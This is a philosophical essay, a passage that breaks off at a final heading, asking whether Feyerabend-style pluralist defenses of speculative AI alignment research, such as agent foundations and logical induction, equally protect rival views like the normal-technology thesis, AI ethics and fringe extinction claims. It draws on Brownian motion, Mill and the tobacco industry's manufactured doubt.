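# Whether pluralist defenses of speculative AI risk research equally protect its rivals and critics

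## The pluralist defense and the test of its consistency

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Some of this work concerns future systems far more capable than today's, and the part that current experiments cannot directly test is speculative alignment research. Critics inside and outside the field ask why anyone should fund or heed research that can be checked against so little evidence. A common pluralist answer is that a young field needs many competing approaches and should not make them prove themselves too early. This answer has a respectable precedent in the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's principle of proliferation, which holds that scientists should develop theories that conflict with accepted ones, even well-confirmed ones.

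But nothing in that answer is specific to AI risk. Other views about AI are also new, contested and hard to test, and some contradict what the defenders of alignment research believe. If the pluralist argument is sound, does it protect those views too?

### Alignment and agent foundations

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, says alignment researchers ask how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. It adds that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. The speculative work begins with this concern, because a developer can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but nobody can test how a system much cleverer than its overseers would behave.

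Agent foundations, the clearest example of speculative alignment research, is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the need for it with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Engineers would therefore like definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure both in a machine. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field's research agendas, the long-term plan is to understand agents rigorously, find out which kinds of safe agent are impossible, and eventually design systems that stay safe when they reason about themselves.

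Logical induction is an example of a result in this field. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin fell, but not uncertainty about mathematics. Its laws require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If it is true that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that claim follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A person who has not worked out the digit would sensibly say 10 percent. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to define what it means to reason well about mathematical claims one has not yet worked out.

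Their definition uses a stock market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ that day, written Pₙ(φ). A slow theorem prover releases more proven sentences as the days pass. The reasoner faces traders, which are programs that turn each day's prices into buy and sell orders. The traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows at most polynomially in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

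The definition rules out a reasoner that keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents as n grows. A trader could keep selling these shares, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make an average of 40 cents a share forever. Only prices that settle near 10 cents prevent this, unless someone finds a quick way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists twelve properties that good reasoning of this kind should have, among them calibration and trust in one's own future judgment. They designed the definition to secure two of the twelve, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from it, which is impressive for a single condition. This bears on AI safety because a machine reasoning about a program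 it cannot fully run, whether another AI's or its own, is in the same position as the person with the unknown digit. Levine gives the case of an agent that must estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before it has any proof either way. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm itself "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

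An experiment on a current model would not show whether this work was worth doing. Someone could ask a language model for the probability that a distant digit of π has a particular value. An answer of 10 percent would only be a fact about the model. An answer of 30 percent would not refute the theorem, and a defender could add that the theory was never about today's models. The open question is whether the definition captures something that will matter in much more capable systems, and no such systems exist to examine.

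Altair (2025), who works in the field, goes further in *Agent foundations*, finding it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant. Altair compares asking for one to asking a theorist for a soldered prototype. In Altair's view, existing models do not show the phenomenon, and the answers already follow from what people know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. Altair's precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without running experiments.

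A reader from outside AI safety replied under the post that humans and current models are both agents to some degree, so there is little reason to expect a theory of agency that describes neither to hold for the first dangerous machine. This is a good objection. Experiments on present systems cannot settle the value of agent foundations, but they could lower our estimate of it by showing that its definition of agency fits neither people nor existing machines.

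### Who still does this work

Logical induction came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was the field's main home for years but no longer is. According to MIRI (2024), it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020, when its leaders also wrote that a research push begun in 2017, separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed". The institute turned to communications and governance in 2023. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, and that the team's members would continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported having been without a job for more than a month and having secured no funding. Several former staff applied for money through a new network called AFFINE and got little.

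The field in 2026 is small and scattered but active. The *Shallow review* lists eight people under agent foundations, compared with an estimated 50 to 100 full-time workers in one branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March, with logical induction on the program. Iliad also planned for 150 to 200 people at a broader conference on the mathematics of alignment in August. New theory keeps appearing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats agents that are part of the world they try to predict. Much of the field's discussion happens on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent foundations* index includes a paper on sequence prediction that Vanessa Kosoy posted in April 2026.

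There is much more money for alignment research in general. In 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit that has since become Resolution, to pursue what Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 461* as under-resourced research bets. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) reports a philanthropic grant of that size for partly automated work on alignment theory and experiment, and the UK program has £27 million. Agent foundations has to compete with all other alignment research for such funds.

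### The rivals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the normal-technology view. They expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, as fast as people and organizations change their habits, and they expect societies to govern it by familiar means. They reject the idea that AI is a new species. Their view is a fundamental rival to speculative alignment research because they think alignment researchers have described the problem incorrectly.

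AI ethics is research on the present social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. A typical study measures whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, or follows what happens to claimants when a welfare office automates its decisions. Many researchers in AI ethics think that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these harms. Some think such talk suits the companies responsible for the harms.

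The fringe claims range from the certainty of extinction to newcomers' announcements of a complete solution to alignment, often in a private vocabulary. MIRI's newsletter carried a conditional version of the extinction claim from staff member Rob Bensinger: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." This slogan shows that there is no clear boundary between the fringe and the alignment community. Calling a claim fringe describes how most researchers treat it and does not settle whether it is true.

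### The argument in premises

The pluralist defense runs roughly as follows.

1. The field is young and has no agreed theory or method.
2. Evidence is scarce, because the systems in question do not exist yet.
3. Early demands for evidence kill good ideas along with bad ones.
4. Therefore, speculative work deserves protection.

Altair gives a cheerful version of the pluralist defense, in which AI safety needs "a million different people doing a million different jobs" and agent foundations is one of the jobs. The defense also depends on the premise that losing a good idea is worse than supporting the bad ones, which people who use the defense tend to leave out. That premise is easy to accept for a mathematician working with a notebook, but it needs an argument when a program is expensive or an idea does damage when people act on it.

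On their face, the premises of the pluralist defense all still hold when the normal-technology view takes the place of "speculative work". The view is young, since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025. Evidence for it is also scarce, because nobody has observed the coming decades of gradual adoption any more than a machine takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the history of earlier technologies, but whether that history is a guide to AI is disputed, as is whether current models are a guide to later ones. And requiring them to prove today that no AI will ever escape control would rule out their view as surely as the matching requirement would rule out agent foundations.

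Read strictly, the pluralist defense does not apply to much of AI ethics, because evidence there is not scarce. Anyone with the program and a suitable set of photographs can measure an error rate. This is no reason to give the work less protection, since it passes the ordinary test of evidence that proponents of the defense ask people to waive for other research. The defense does apply to some theoretical work in AI ethics about the long run, such as how automation might concentrate power over decades, because evidence on those questions is scarce.

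The field's youth, the lack of evidence and the danger of suppressing a good idea are all reasons to let people work on the hypothesis that advanced AI will kill everyone, but they don't justify certainty that it will. If evidence is scarce, nobody has enough of it to be certain either of extinction or that AI is harmless.

Every premise of the pluralist defense also applies to a newcomer who announces a solution. This is a problem for the defense, because an argument that protects every post by everyone can't help a funder with one grant or a moderator with one hour decide what to support or read. Its defenders need to say what a view must do to qualify for protection.

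One condition that all the parties could meet would be to state a claim clearly enough that an opponent can say what would count against it. Proof is the more obvious candidate, since a competent logician can check the theorems on logical induction, while many announced solutions contain nothing to check. The grant announcement similarly argues that theory in general has more sources of ground truth than the empirical pursuit of better scores. But a proof certifies the mathematics and leaves open its relevance to future AI, which was the outside reader's original complaint. Requiring proof would also exclude the normal-technology view and AI ethics, neither of which deals in theorems.

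Some defenders would rather protect speculative work on the condition that the harm it addresses is enormous. This has the form of a general rule, but in practice it settles the dispute in advance, because Narayanan and Kapoor contest the size of the danger. Altair is open-minded about which mathematics will turn out to be right, but treats the arrival of powerful and by default deadly agents as established. That is pluralism about solutions to one agreed problem. Protecting the normal-technology view and AI ethics requires problem-level pluralism, which is openness to rival accounts of what the problem is. The four-line argument gives no reason to limit pluralism to solutions.

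### Toleration, support and influence

"Protection" can mean toleration (the freedom to pursue and publish a view), support (money, posts and attention) or influence (weight in public decisions). MIRI stopped supporting its agent foundations team, but the work was welcome to continue with funding from elsewhere. In the discussion under the June 2024 newsletter, a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member added that they personally considered its existence "net-positive". This position is consistent, and so is that of a funder who welcomes the work of a critic of alignment research but declines to fund it.

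The pluralist defense gets weaker as the protection it is used to justify grows from toleration to support to influence. Its premises are roughly strong enough to justify toleration, which requires little. Support is harder to justify because money that pays one researcher's salary can't pay another's. Altair hopes for as many people in agent foundations as there once were in nuclear physics or cosmology. If several views are all new and short of evidence, those traits can't decide which to support, so someone has to compare their promise. When it comes to influence, a government acts on somebody's view whether it bans or permits a technology, so scarce evidence is a reason for caution about every view, including the speculative one.

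A related distinction, between pursuit and acceptance, cuts across these. Researchers pursue a theory when they work on it to see where it leads, and accept it when they believe it or act on it. Resolution describes its portfolio as bets "all of which could fail", which is how people talk about pursuit. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair judges that one more person would do more good slowing AI down than doing agent foundations, but works on the theory because that is where Altair's own talents lie. This is coherent, because a researcher can pursue an approach without ranking it first or believing that it will work.

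This distinction explains much of the quarrel under Altair's post. One commenter defended armchair work by listing ideas that began that way, among them Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments. The outside reader answered that scientists came to rely on such ideas only after checking them against experiment. They can both be right, because the list supports pursuing speculative ideas, while the answer opposes accepting them before they are tested.

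The pluralist defense only supports pursuing a line of research. It does not justify a ban on advanced AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's right to a hearing does not imply that governments can worry less about advanced AI.

### One rule, unequal shares

Symmetry means applying the same entry condition to every view, even though the results may differ. For example, a funder might pay for any project whose applicants state beforehand what finding would make them stop. A mathematician might name an impossibility theorem, and an auditor of hiring software might name an error rate below some threshold. A newcomer who couldn't name any such finding would not be funded. The newcomer could not complain of inconsistency, because the same rule applied to all three, although anyone could still argue that the rule is a bad one.

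Equal shares of funding would be a bad idea, because they depend on how one counts research agendas. The *Shallow review* lists agent foundations and "tiling agents", the study of how a system could modify itself and keep its goals, as separate agendas, and Abram Demski appears under both. Suppose speculative alignment research, the normal-technology view and AI ethics each receive a third of some budget. If the alignment researchers then register as ten agendas, equal shares give them ten-twelfths, so a field could multiply its income by subdividing.

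Someone breaches symmetry when they enforce a condition against one view and waive it for another, even though the rule names no difference between the views that would explain the exception. An alignment researcher does this if they demand decades of adoption data from Narayanan and Kapoor but don't require experiments from agent foundations. An AI ethicist does it if they dismiss agent foundations as untestable while relying on equally untested claims about the long-run concentration of power.

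### Evidence of a breach

Real breaches of pluralist consistency are harder to establish than invented ones, mostly because members of a research community hold different views. If one alignment researcher praises pluralism and a colleague calls the normal-technology view foolish, neither has contradicted themselves. Published statements are strongest as evidence when a single author states a rule and then judges a rival. But they show only the rule the author professes, and the same author may act differently when awarding grants. Philosophical analysis can establish what the pluralist defense commits its users to, but determining whether they honor those commitments requires evidence of their conduct.

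Studies of citation and co-authorship measure researchers' conduct on a large scale. They can show that two communities ignore each other, but they are much worse at showing why. A paper on logical induction has little reason to cite one on welfare algorithms, and two groups with different subjects would have little contact even without a double standard. Surveys provide more direct evidence of motives, though people may not report them accurately.

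Records of how forums and funders treated their critics are the most direct evidence on this question, but also the easiest to misread. People who feel mistreated write about it more often than people who got an ordinary rejection or an ordinary welcome. A critic's rejected post or application is weak evidence of unequal treatment unless someone finds that an insider's work of similar quality was accepted.

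Formal models of how a research community should divide its effort rely on assumptions rather than observations of anyone's behavior. They derive a division of labor from each approach's assumed chance of success and how quickly the benefit of adding researchers is assumed to decline. Such a model can show that a policy defeats its own purpose, for example by sending everyone to the approach that looks best today. But it can't settle the disagreement between alignment researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, and AI ethicists, because they disagree about the chances of success that the model assumes.

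## What Feyerabend's case for many theories protects, and where it stops

Feyerabend defended the proliferation of theories with physics in mind, not young fields. Physics had theories that worked extremely well, and he complained that physicists used this success as a reason to turn newcomers away. This is awkward for the pluralist defense of alignment research, whose first premise is that the field has no agreed theory yet. Depending on how his argument works, it may still cover alignment research, but it may also protect views that the field's defenders would rather exclude.

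### The theory that was there first

In his 1962 essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend argued against the seemingly sensible rule that a new theory must be consistent with the theories scientists in its field already accept.

Suppose the accepted theory fits every observation anyone has made, and someone proposes a second theory that agrees with it on all those observations and differs only where nobody has looked. Under the rule, scientists must reject the second theory, even though every observation that supports the first supports the second just as well. The only reason Feyerabend could find for rejecting it was that the other theory came first, which he thought a strange principle for people who call themselves empiricists. Appealing to coherence doesn't justify the rule either, since coherence usually favors the more general theory, which is often the newer one.

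Feyerabend's most important argument is that scientists sometimes won't discover the facts that count against an accepted theory unless they are already developing alternatives to it. This answers the objection that there is no harm in keeping the accepted theory until such facts appear and looking for alternatives then.

### Brownian motion

Through a good microscope, you can see very fine specks of dust in water jiggle constantly. Physicists had known this for most of the nineteenth century. They also had the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids a machine that runs forever on heat drawn from surroundings at one even temperature. A jiggling speck is a tiny machine of that kind. Friction slows it almost at once and the water sets it moving again, so heat keeps turning into motion with no temperature difference, which can't happen if the second law has no exceptions.

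The speck's jiggling under the microscope refuted the second law, but nobody could show that it did. Feyerabend points out that a direct proof would have needed two measurements. One was of the speck's exact motion, to work out its energy and how much it used pushing through the water. The other was of the heat in the surrounding water, precise enough to show that the water had lost exactly as much energy as the speck had gained. No instrument could make either measurement, so a physicist who trusted the second law could attribute the jiggling to currents or vibration and get on with other work.

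A rival theory changed this. The kinetic theory treats heat as the motion of molecules, so the second law becomes a rule about averages, and now and then more molecules will hit a speck on one side than on the other. In 1905 Albert Einstein used the theory to calculate how far a speck should drift:

average of x² = 2Dt, with D = RT / (6πηaN)

Here x is the drift along one direction after a time t, T is the temperature, η is the liquid's viscosity, a is the speck's radius, R is the gas constant, and N is the number of molecules in a mole, the standard unit chemists use for amounts of a substance. For a speck a thousandth of a millimeter wide in water, Einstein calculated a typical drift of about six thousandths of a millimeter in a minute. Because the average square of the drift is proportional to time, the speck typically drifts only twice as far in four minutes as in one.

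With this formula, experimenters could measure the speck's drift instead of its speed. The true speed changes in less than a millionth of a second, so a person timing the speck through a microscope gets a different answer depending on how often they look. Drift can be measured with a clock and a grid, but nobody working from thermodynamics alone had a reason to average the squares of drifts. Jean Perrin measured the drift and found what Einstein had predicted, and physicists gave up the idea that the second law has no exceptions.

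Feyerabend concluded that scientists who exclude alternatives to a theory also lose the facts they could discover only through those alternatives. Bschir (2024), in *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, quotes his view that scientists should test a whole set of "partly overlapping, factually adequate, but mutually inconsistent theories".

Feyerabend got the example from the physicist David Bohm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier had proposed that a hidden fluid below the quantum level produces the apparent randomness of quantum events. Critics called this untestable metaphysics. Bohm and Vigier answered that atoms had once been just as hidden, and that another Einstein might find a test for their theory too.

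Feyerabend suggested that quantum uncertainty might be overturned in the same way, but so far it hasn't been. Bohm's work did, however, help lead the physicist John Bell to a 1964 theorem that let experimenters test a large class of hidden-variable theories. The results contradicted that class, though not Bohm's own theory, and supported quantum mechanics, the established theory. So a rival theory led people to a fact they would not otherwise have looked for, but proliferation doesn't guarantee that the rival will win.

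### How much the example proves

The philosopher Ronald Laymon denied that the refuting facts were hidden in the way Feyerabend claimed. Couvalis, in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, defends the strong form of the claim, that nobody had refuted or could have refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions came true. Louis-Georges Gouy in the 1880s and Henri Poincaré in 1904 both remarked that Brownian motion seemed to break the law. But they only suspected a violation, and Gouy at least was already thinking in terms of molecules, so this history probably helps Couvalis's case more than it hurts it.

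The word "could" is harder to defend. In 2010 physicists in Texas measured the instantaneous speed of a Brownian particle, a glass bead in air, which Feyerabend had thought impossible. They used the kinetic theory to design the experiment, but it is no longer obvious that a very patient believer in thermodynamics could never have made the same measurement.

This may not matter much for policy, because a fact that nobody has a reason to look for stays as hidden as one that nobody can see. Feyerabend gives an example of the first, weaker kind in *Against Method*. General relativity had explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Robert Dicke pointed out that if the sun were slightly flattened, Newton's theory would explain part of the drift after all, and Einstein's would then predict too much. Dicke and a colleague measured the sun and reported that it was 52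 kilometers wider at the equator than from pole to pole, enough to put Einstein's prediction off by three seconds of arc. Later measurements found a rounder sun, and relativity survived, but Newton's supposedly refuted theory had given people a reason to measure the sun's shape.

These examples show that rival theories are sometimes necessary, but Feyerabend thought scientists should always welcome them. To support this stronger claim, he needs the premise that nobody can tell in advance which rival will turn out to be necessary, as the kinetic theory did. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, finds this premise in Feyerabend's work and defends it, arguing that research planners are wrong to assume they can predict what future research will contain.

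Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that a field does better with one framework at a time. As Shaw explains, Kuhn's reasons were that scientists who share a framework needn't keep arguing about fundamentals, have some assurance that their puzzles have solutions, and can train students quickly from textbooks. Kuhn also thought that ordinary work within a framework would produce its own anomalies, so nobody had to develop rival theories to find them. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, use Brownian motion as a counterexample to this last point, and it does look like one. But sharing a framework does save time and effort, as Kuhn says. Each additional rival takes some of both, and one good example doesn't show that the next rival will be worth it.

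### Tenacity and Mill

New theories usually have serious problems at first. If scientists admitted rival theories but dropped each one at the first contrary result, proliferation would achieve very little, so Feyerabend added the principle of tenacity, which allows people to keep working on a theory despite evidence against it.

Feyerabend argues from history that no theory has ever agreed with all the known facts in its domain. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and the next year Walter Kaufmann announced that his measurements of fast electrons were incompatible with the basic assumption of Lorentz and Einstein. Lorentz was ready to give up, but Einstein held on because the theories that fitted Kaufmann's data better seemed to him improbable on wider grounds. Max Planck then reanalyzed the experiment and found it inconclusive. Another apparent refutation, by D. C. Miller, had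 no satisfactory explanation until 1955, twenty-five years after Miller finished his experiments. A strict rule of rejecting theories that conflict with evidence would have eliminated relativity soon after it was published.

Feyerabend refused to limit how long someone may hold on to a failing theory. Tenacity was meant to give theories "breathing space", and Shaw reports that Feyerabend thought they might need it at any stage of their development. This position is consistent, but it means that no amount of failure ever obliges anyone to give up a theory. It also widens his original argument considerably, because tenacity protects theories that don't fit the known facts, while in 1962 he was defending rivals that did.

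The principles of proliferation and tenacity avoid absurdity because they concern which theories to pursue, not which to accept. Shaw (2018), in *A Pluralism Worth Having*, treats them together as a logic of theory pursuit and adopts the philosopher C. S. Peirce's idea that economic considerations should limit them.

Feyerabend later found support in John Stuart Mill. Tsou's *Feyerabend's Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s* dates Feyerabend's reading of *On Liberty* to about 1968 or 1969, and his first published discussion of it to 1970. Mill argued against silencing an opinion because it may be true or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, he argued, people who never have to answer it will hold the true opinion as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

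The last reason adds to the Brownian motion example because it applies even when the accepted theory is right. Feyerabend had already described the same decay in the 1962 essay, where a community with a single theory standardizes its instruments and then its vocabulary, and teaches both to children, until nobody can imagine an alternative. People explain away results that don't fit or put them aside for later. He illustrated this with the belief in witchcraft, which for a long time could accommodate any evidence.

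Mill also thought people had to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers. He held that someone may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish them for shouting the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His case for liberty covers toleration, and it weakens as an opinion gets closer to action, which matters for any doctrine about danger.

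### "Anything goes"

Most people know Feyerabend for the phrase "anything goes." Kusch observes in *Epistemological Anarchism Meets Epistemic Voluntarism* that the phrase makes no sense as a rule, because a rule has to distinguish what one should do from what one shouldn't.

On one reading, "anything goes" is a joke at the expense of the rationalist, the philosopher who insists that science must have universal rules. Feyerabend goes through the history of science and finds, for each proposed rule, a great discovery that broke it. If the rationalist still demands a rule without exceptions, the only one left is empty. Feyerabend later described the slogan as the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who has taken a closer look at history. This reading also fits a self-description quoted in Lloyd (1996), in which the anarchist is "like an undercover agent" who plays the game of Reason to undercut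 its authority.

Shaw has argued for a more literal reading, in which the slogan follows from the two principles. Proliferation allows anyone to introduce a theory, however badly it clashes with what scientists accept, and tenacity allows them to keep it despite any evidence against it. Together, the principles imply that no theory is ever off limits for pursuit.

Neither reading supports a claim to special treatment. If the slogan is a joke about rules, it doesn't protect agent foundations or anything else. If it follows from proliferation and tenacity, it equally protects the pursuit of agent foundations, of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and of any newly invented theory.

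### Cranks and astrologers

In his 1964 essay *Realism and Instrumentalism*, Feyerabend distinguished cranks from respectable thinkers by the research they do once they have adopted an idea, not by the idea's content. The crank goes on defending the idea in its first, undeveloped form. He won't test it on the cases that seem to favor his opponents, and may not admit that there is a problem. The respectable thinker finds out what the difficulties are, learns the state of knowledge in the field and works on the objections.

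On Feyerabend's view, someone can therefore be a crank while defending a true theory. In 1975, 186 scientists, 18 of them Nobel laureates, signed a public statement against astrology. Feyerabend replied that the signatories did not know what they were talking about. As he told it, when the BBC tried to interview some of the laureates, they declined because they had never studied astrology. He compared them unfavorably with the people who wrote a fifteenth-century manual on witches, because those people had studied their subject.

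Shaw and Bschir explain in *Paul Feyerabend's Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* that Feyerabend valued systems like astrology mainly for the meaning they gave to people who held them, and that he was attacking scientists and philosophers who wanted to impose their own outlook everywhere. He was not claiming that astrology is true.

The scientists could fairly have replied that their time was limited, and that a physicist who knows how weakly a distant planet pulls on a newborn baby does not need to learn to cast a horoscope. This is a good reason to ignore astrology, but a weaker reason to sign a statement whose weight comes from the signatories' expertise. Feyerabend's standard seems fair if it applies only to people who publicly condemn a view.

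The crank distinction can't be a condition for toleration, because it concerns what people do after they adopt an idea. A newcomer has to be free to adopt the idea before anyone can apply the distinction. It works better as a condition for support, since a funder can ask what an applicant has done about the best objections so far. The distinction also classifies people rather than views. A moderator who has met ten cranks with solutions to alignment knows that the odds are poor for the eleventh person who offers one, but has learned very little else about whether that person is a crank.

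Feyerabend's later political writings seem to drop the distinction. By 1978 he held that in a free society all traditions should have "equal rights and equal access to the centers of power", a line Bschir quotes. This would give traditions influence without requiring them to earn it. Tsou traces the change to the mid-1960s. Until then, Feyerabend had thought that testability separated science from non-science, so myths and metaphysics were useful mainly for criticizing scientific theories. He then gave up that criterion and began to treat them as full alternatives to science.

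Some readers find more continuity. Shaw thinks that even in politics Feyerabend had no place for experts who refuse to take criticism seriously. Kidd (2016), in *What's So Great about Science?*, reads the later work as a call for vigilance toward every authority, including science and liberal democracy. That principle is attractive but different, since watching the powerful closely doesn't require giving everyone a share of their power.

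The claim about equal access does not follow from the Brownian motion example. The kinetic theory helped physics because people could work on it, which did not require giving its supporters political power. Feyerabend's argument for equal access was moral. Kidd (2010), in *Pluralism and the 'Problem of Reality'*, connects it with Mill's belief that people flourish, and knowledge grows, where there are many ways of life. Bschir finds that Feyerabend never worked out a systematic ethical foundation for his pluralism, and adds that his "traditions" are ways of living as well as ways of seeing the world; a research agenda in alignment is hardly a way of living.

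### Doubt for sale

People with something to sell can use Feyerabend's case for many theories. In the 1950s, when studies had begun to link cigarettes to lung cancer, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to keep the question open. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe this campaign and report that some of the scientists who had helped the industry, such as Frederick Seitz, later attacked climate science. They think journalists misled the public by giving both sides equal time when far more experts were on one side, but they accept pluralism in the early stages of a question.

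Much of this campaign falls outside Feyerabend's argument, because a company that only keeps asking for more proof has not proposed a rival theory that could direct an experimenter to a new fact. But some of the doubters did have a theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that certain genes might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. This was a real rival theory, and it could be tested on identical twins. They share their genes, so if Fisher was right, a twin who smokes should be in no more danger than one who doesn't. Finnish researchers later followed pairs in which only one twin smoked and found that the smokers tended to die first.

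Fisher's hypothesis therefore did what Feyerabend wanted rival theories to do. Scientists were right to pursue it, and the evidence against smoking is stronger because they did. But it was a terrible reason to delay warning smokers. Pursuing a hypothesis doesn't require accepting it, and the tobacco companies profited by blurring that distinction.

Shaw thinks Feyerabend's philosophy can partly cope with manufactured doubt. A follower of Feyerabend would look for climate skeptics who are not cranks, the ones who answer objections, and give them a hearing, and would not trust a consensus until the alternatives had had a fair chance. Shaw sees gaps in this approach. Feyerabend did not say what to do if no respectable skeptic turns up. Open argument also works badly when sponsors hide their role, as drug companies do when they ghostwrite papers, because critics can't challenge a role they don't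 know about. There is also evidence that just hearing about disagreement among scientists lowers public support for climate policy, so a debate that is good for science may do harm outside it.

In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to say when dissent harms science itself. They observed that climate scientists lose time answering useless objections, and that some become afraid to report their results plainly. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four things are true together:

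1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates the established standards of the field.
3. The dissenters are so anxious to avoid false alarms, which cost producers money, that they accept more danger to the public.
4. The people who would bear the one risk are mostly not the people who would bear the other.

The tobacco case meets all four criteria. But Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can use such criteria to identify bad dissent reliably, because scientists disagree about the standards too, and discouraging harmful critics may also deter useful ones. Boaz Miller responded in 2021 with revised conditions, including an unjust distribution of risk and a demand for evidence outside the range that scientists accept.

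An alignment researcher might want to use these criteria against people who say that AI is under control. The first is easy to satisfy if the hypothesis is that advanced AI could kill everyone. The second is harder, because it requires critics to have violated established standards, and the pluralist defense begins by saying that the field has no agreed method. A researcher who defends agent foundations on that basis can't then fault Narayanan and Kapoor for violating the field's standards.

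The criteria also concern how people do their research and who bears the risk, not who likes the conclusion. AI companies may welcome the view that AI is a normal technology, and some AI ethicists think the same companies welcome talk of superintelligence. Such approval would not make either view manufactured doubt.

### Four views of AI

Applying Feyerabend's argument to AI means asking whether each view contradicts something that others accept, and whether it could lead people to facts that the others would miss. No theory of AI has the standing that thermodynamics had in 1900, and people disagree about which side is dominant. The argument still applies because Feyerabend's conclusion was about sets of conflicting theories, and such a set can help people find facts they would otherwise miss even if no theory in it is dominant.

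The most important disagreement between agent foundations and other approaches is about safety methods. If people in the field are right about these, then anyone who expects testing and patching today's models to be enough for safety is wrong. Logical induction also contradicts the textbook ideal of a perfect reasoner, but that conflict matters less because nobody thought real reasoners met that ideal.

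A precise definition of a goal might help uncover hidden facts by giving engineers something to measure inside a machine, much as Einstein's formula gave Perrin something to measure under the microscope. Until that happens, agent foundations is in the same position as the kinetic theory before 1905, or Bohm's theory when he defended it, and Feyerabend would have protected all three.

This argument poses a problem for Altair, who finds it hard to see how experiments are relevant at all. A theory that never leads to any observations can't uncover a fact the way the kinetic theory did. Altair could reply that a proof can expose an error too, since a theorem showing that some kind of safe agent is impossible would rule out any plan that relied on one. This is a good reply, but it commits the field to producing theorems that bear on other people's plans, not just elegant ones.

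**The normal-technology view** passes at least as easily. It contradicts the belief that powerful AI will be something like a new species, and it leads researchers to facts that a person worried about takeover has little reason to collect, such as how many years a hospital takes to change its procedures after a program starts outperforming its doctors. If hospitals, courts and factories changed as fast as the software does, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If they kept changing slowly while the software improved enormously, that would be strong evidence against forecasts that capable machines will quickly transform the world. Feyerabend asked for tests of this kind, in which two theories that both fit the past make different predictions.

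**AI ethics** has perhaps the best record of finding hidden facts. In an invented example, an engineer tests a face-recognition program on 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of darker-skinned women. The program gets 30 of those 100 wrong, and 9 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is 96.1 percent, which will please an engineer who believes overall accuracy is what matters. The 30 percent error rate was in the data all along, but nobody would split the photographs into groups without a different idea of what could go wrong. The error rate was hidden only in the weaker sense, as in the case of Dicke and the sun.

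The conflict between AI ethics and alignment research is a less clear case. Much of it concerns which harms deserve attention first, and people can disagree about that while accepting the same facts. Feyerabend's argument from testing doesn't apply to such disagreements, although Mill's argument does. Feyerabend's does apply to the factual claims that some AI ethicists make, such as the claim that talk of superintelligence weakens regulation of present systems. Alignment researchers have reason to want somebody to check that claim, since they are badly placed to notice such an effect themselves.

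The fringe claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI contradicts nearly every other view, and people who hold it have a strong motive to look for flaws in each proposed safety method. That makes them useful, but their certainty adds nothing, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 30 percent would have reason to look for the same flaws.

A proposed complete solution to alignment written in a private vocabulary can't yet serve as a test of other views, because nobody can say whether it contradicts them until someone translates it. Feyerabend's argument doesn't count against letting the solution's author continue, but it gives nobody else a reason to join in. The author's response to the first serious objection will show which of Feyerabend's two types they belong to.

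### Wanting critics

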